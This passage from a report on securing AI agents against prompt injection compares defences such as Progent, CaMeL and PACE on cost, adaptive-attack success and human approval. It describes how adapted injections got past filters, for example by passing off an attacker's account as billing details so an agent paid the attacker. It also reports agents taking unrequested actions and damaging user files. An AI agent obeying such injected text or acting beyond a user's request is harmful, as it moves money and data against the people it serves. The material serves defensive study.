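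The measured overhead also depends on the baseline. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a web agent that writes and tests a whole program before interacting with the live site. This agent costs twice as much and takes 3.8 times as long as an ordinary agent that can use both web pages and APIs. Compared with an agent that can use only web pages, the same runs cost 4.4 times as much and take 5.5 times as long.

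Some later papers report smaller increases. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies labels to browser agents, reports a cost of $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without the defence. *Kairos* (2026) uses fixed rules for most calls and consults a model about the rest, which increases token use by 17.7% in normal use and 33.6% under attack. Checks on delegated authority mostly add network delay, which *CAPMAS* (2026) found grows roughly in line with the number of agents in the chain.

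A shared test would settle some of these disagreements, but *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogued benchmarks for tracing what agents do and found none that tests the complete chain from sources to actions.

### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's standard attacks are a fixed set of texts. A filter can score well by recognising their wording, whereas a real attacker can rewrite a message until it works. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to imitate such an attacker:

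1. AutoDojo takes known attack texts and counts how often each one succeeds against the defended agent.
2. A language model studies the counts, guesses what kind of defence is at work and writes a new version.
3. AutoDojo tests the new version, adds it to the ranking and repeats the process, six times in total.

The attacker sees only whether an attack worked and knows nothing about the defence's internals. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the results were:

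| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack succeeds | Adapted attack succeeds | Tasks finished without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | Filters the text the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | Has a model compare actions with a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Enforces a list of permitted calls | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
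| CaMeL | Fixes the plan and checks where arguments came from | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard removes sentences that look like instructions. One adapted attack got past it by presenting the attacker's account number as ordinary billing information, and the agent paid the attacker. Rewording helps much less against Progent and CaMeL because their final checks don't depend on how the text is worded.

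The adapted attacks are sometimes weaker than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written texts. Both columns matter because a real attacker could use whichever attack worked better.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left more open. With PIGuard in place, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request named the action and all its details. The rate rose to 31.1% when the agent had to read some details from a document, and to 54.2% when the user told it to do whatever a document said, although that last group had only 24 cases. "Pay the attached invoice" is in the middle group, and the bookkeeper could make it safer by naming the supplier and the amount.

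### The test of Progent

In Progent, a language model writes the list of permitted tool calls and can update it during the task, while ordinary software enforces it. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit the model. They injected text that described a harmful action as a harmless step the user had already authorised, to persuade the model to add that action to the list.

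They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. They ran eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo areas against every attack goal in that area, three times over:

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking attacks that succeeded | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging attacks that succeeded | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
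| Office attacks that succeeded | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average tasks finished under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped, but the office tasks provide no evidence either way because none of their attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. Excluding those tasks, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

The 2.6% is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers, because it comes from a single attack that Narisetty and colleagues wrote by hand. They suggest that the attack's softer wording may have made the agent itself less likely to follow it. Progent also held up reasonably well against AutoDojo's automated search, which is a harder test. Adapted attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 7.7% of the time across five models.

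Progent's drawbacks varied much more between tests than its protection did. In tests by Narisetty and colleagues, it required about 15 times as many model calls and lowered task completion by 18 percentage points. Ma and colleagues, who had the stronger GPT-4o write the rules, found a drop of at most 11 points on AgentDojo. But on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents using Progent finished fewer than 7% of tasks, compared with 37% to 47% for undefended agents. A list of permitted calls is hard to write when you can't tell from the user's request which calls the task will need.

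### PACE and its proof

PACE, from October 2026, combines a check on where data came from with a check on what the user authorised. For each tool call, it does the following:

1. It freezes the call so that the arguments can't change during the check, and records in a graph where each argument came from.
2. The path check looks for a route in the graph from secret or untrusted data to a harmful effect. If it finds one, it proposes the cheapest way to cut the route, which often means blocking the call.
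3. The effect check lists what the call would do, such as which resource it would change, and compares this with permissions derived only from the user's request.
4. PACE combines the two results and runs, changes or refuses the call.

Li and colleagues prove that if their PACE-C version approves a call, no route in the graph still connects a dangerous source to the harmful effect, and the user's request authorises every effect on the list. They assume that the tool descriptions are accurate and complete. The proof doesn't cover influence missing from the graph, such as a secret that the model has reworded.

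All the experiments used a different version, PACE-P. It can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it. It can also repair a call without rechecking it, and release some low-impact calls that fail the authorisation or budget check. **The proof therefore doesn't cover the tested system.** In particular, a restored call may still depend on untrusted data.

In a component test on AgentDyn, the path check proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls. With the path check alone, the agent finished no tasks. When the effect check could restore calls, the agent finished 36.7% of tasks. PACE-C can't restore blocked calls, so it would probably be far less useful than PACE-P on such tasks.

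In the main tests, which covered eight benchmarks and three models, PACE-P had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Task completion fell by at most 2.92 percentage points. But on the smaller set of AgentDyn tasks in the component test, completion dropped from 66.7% to 33.3%. On one benchmark, the worst group of attacks still succeeded 30.8% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 50.5% without a defence.

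Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive search on 30 AgentDojo cases, with up to 50 attempts per case. It succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE-P. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE-P could be as high as 11.4%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Every target was an action the user had not authorised, which is what the effect check looks for.

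A harder case is an attack that makes the user authorise the harm. *ToolFence* reports that its own system, which also checks where arguments come from, wrongly allowed five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. A bookkeeper who copied a fraudster's account number into a payment request would cause the same failure.

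### What approval costs

Many of these defences send doubtful actions to a person, so their results depend on how well people judge those actions. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant in a short simulation of one day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a pass for an airport lounge.

| | Approve every action | A model decides which actions need approval | The user sets rules in advance |
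|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approval requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Even people who saw every action approved two fifths of the unrequested ones. In the second group, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants for approval, so human approvals caused every miss. The third group could have blocked whole categories of action, but chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about.

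Participants spent only a couple of minutes on the decisions, so fatigue isn't the main cause of this. Many of the actions looked helpful. Among participants asked about every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post about the trip. Nothing real was at stake, which may have made people more lenient. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the third group, so assignment wasn't fully random.

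Fatigue also weakens user review. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

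Many commercial agents instead have a second model approve actions, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that users may have little or no control over that model. Consulting a model also adds delay: in one *ToolFence* test, doing so for every call took 3.6 times as long as using no defence. Letting fixed rules handle familiar calls reduced this to 1.8 times and stopped slightly more attacks.

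Labels can replace some approvals, but Kolluri and colleagues point out that this works only for approvals meant to stop attacks. A person may still need to catch the model's own mistakes.

Better prompts should help with both. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, a request to transfer €8,000 to an account doesn't show that the account number came from an email. The bookkeeper needs to see that source and the account number in the supplier register.

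### Three checks that fail together

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of bad outputs. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of bad outputs defeat all three checks for the same reason, such as a forged invoice that each of them reads. Each check still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining bad outputs. If those misses are independent, the total is

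0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

This is 50 times the first result. Adding more checks that read the same invoice can't bring it below 5%.

SecInfer, a defence that *ToolFence* includes in its comparison, has a model work through a task along five separate paths and combines the answers. But every path reads the same injected text, so all five can give the same wrong account number. With Qwen3-max, attacks against SecInfer succeeded 3.1% of the time on AgentDojo but 50.2% on a benchmark of longer attacks.

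Checks that look for different faults combine much better. In the test with 285 unauthorised calls, ToolFence's four limits were added one at a time. Restricting which tools the agent could use stopped 31 calls, and restricting where the arguments came from stopped another 23. Restricting each call to the right stage of the task stopped 113 more, and limiting how often the agent could use a permission stopped another 113. That left the five calls with the landlord's account number. Calls that broke the last two limits were deliberately added to the test, so the counts don't show how common each fault is in practice.

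### A thousand supplier payments

Suppose the company makes 1,000 supplier payments a month, and the agents get the account number wrong in ten of them. Each of the three checks misses 10% of the wrong payments and raises a false alarm on 2% of the correct ones. The false alarms are independent, and the bookkeeper resolves every held payment correctly. The company can hold a payment after one alarm or wait for two:

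| | Wrong payments that go out, independent misses | Wrong payments that go out, 5% shared misses | Correct payments held |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm is enough | 0.01 a month | 0.50 a month | 58 a month |
| Two alarms needed | 0.28 a month | 0.58 a month | 1 a month |

If one alarm is enough to hold a payment, a wrong payment goes out about once every eight years if the alarms miss errors independently, but once every two months if they miss the same ones. At €8,000 per invoice, the shared misses put an average of €4,000 a month at risk. The bookkeeper also has to examine about 68 held payments a month, only ten of which are wrong. At ten minutes each, that takes about 11 hours.

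Requiring two alarms removes nearly all false alarms. If the checks tend to miss the same invoices, this barely increases the number of wrong payments, because the forged invoices that cause most of the losses don't set off any alarm. If the checks miss invoices independently, it increases wrong payments 28-fold. The company therefore needs to know which case applies before it chooses the rule.

The assumption about the bookkeeper matters even more. If the bookkeeper approved 40% of the wrong payments that the checks held, the rate at which Yan's participants approved unrequested actions, about four would go out each month under the one-alarm rule. Improving the automatic checks would hardly change that. Phoning the supplier should work much better than glancing at a prompt, provided the bookkeeper makes the call.

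A fourth check that uses different evidence would also help. If it independently missed 10% of the payments that got past the other three, the loss from shared misses would fall from one payment every two months to one every 20 months. But the 5% may not stay constant, because a fraudster who discovers which forged invoices get through will send more of them.

### Choosing defences for each action

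A company can choose its defences by asking how hard an action is to reverse and how far its effects reach. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses a similar division, based on reversibility and impact, to decide which actions need approval. Combined with the evidence on costs, this suggests the following procedure:

1. **List the worst effect of each tool.** Treat a tool as irreversible until somebody has shown how to reverse it.
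2. **Work out who could be affected before anyone notices.** This may be only the current session, later sessions and other agents, or people outside the company.
3. **Choose the starting defences from the table.**

| Can the company reverse it? | How far does it reach? | Example | Defences to start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, fully | The agent's own workspace | Editing a draft | Sandbox and a saved copy, without approval |
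| Yes, fully | Later sessions or other agents | Storing a note about a supplier | Labels that stay with the note, quarantine for untrusted text, and a check before another agent relies on it |
| Yes, at a known cost | Outside the company | Placing an order with a cancellation fee | Staging, a spending limit and a tested undo action |
| With difficulty or not at all | Inside the company | Deleting the only copy of a record | Staging and human approval, or no access to the tool |
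| With difficulty or not at all | Outside the company | Paying a new account or sending private files | Staging, limits on where the data may come from or go, a check against a trusted record, and human approval |

4. **Make sure that at least one check uses different evidence**, such as the register lookup for a payment.
5. **Decide as much as possible with fixed rules.** Block forbidden actions first, allow the low-risk ones, and send only the rest to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends describing the action in plain language, marking how reversible it is, and keeping the agent paused if nobody answers.
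6. **Test the whole combination.** Run it on a month of ordinary work to count lost tasks, false alarms and approvals, and then against an attacker who can keep adapting. Repeat this when the model or the tools change.

Under this procedure, the office agent can edit its invoice table in a sandbox without approval. It can also pay the registered account up to a set limit without approval, so the bookkeeper only reviews payments that go to other accounts or exceed the limit.
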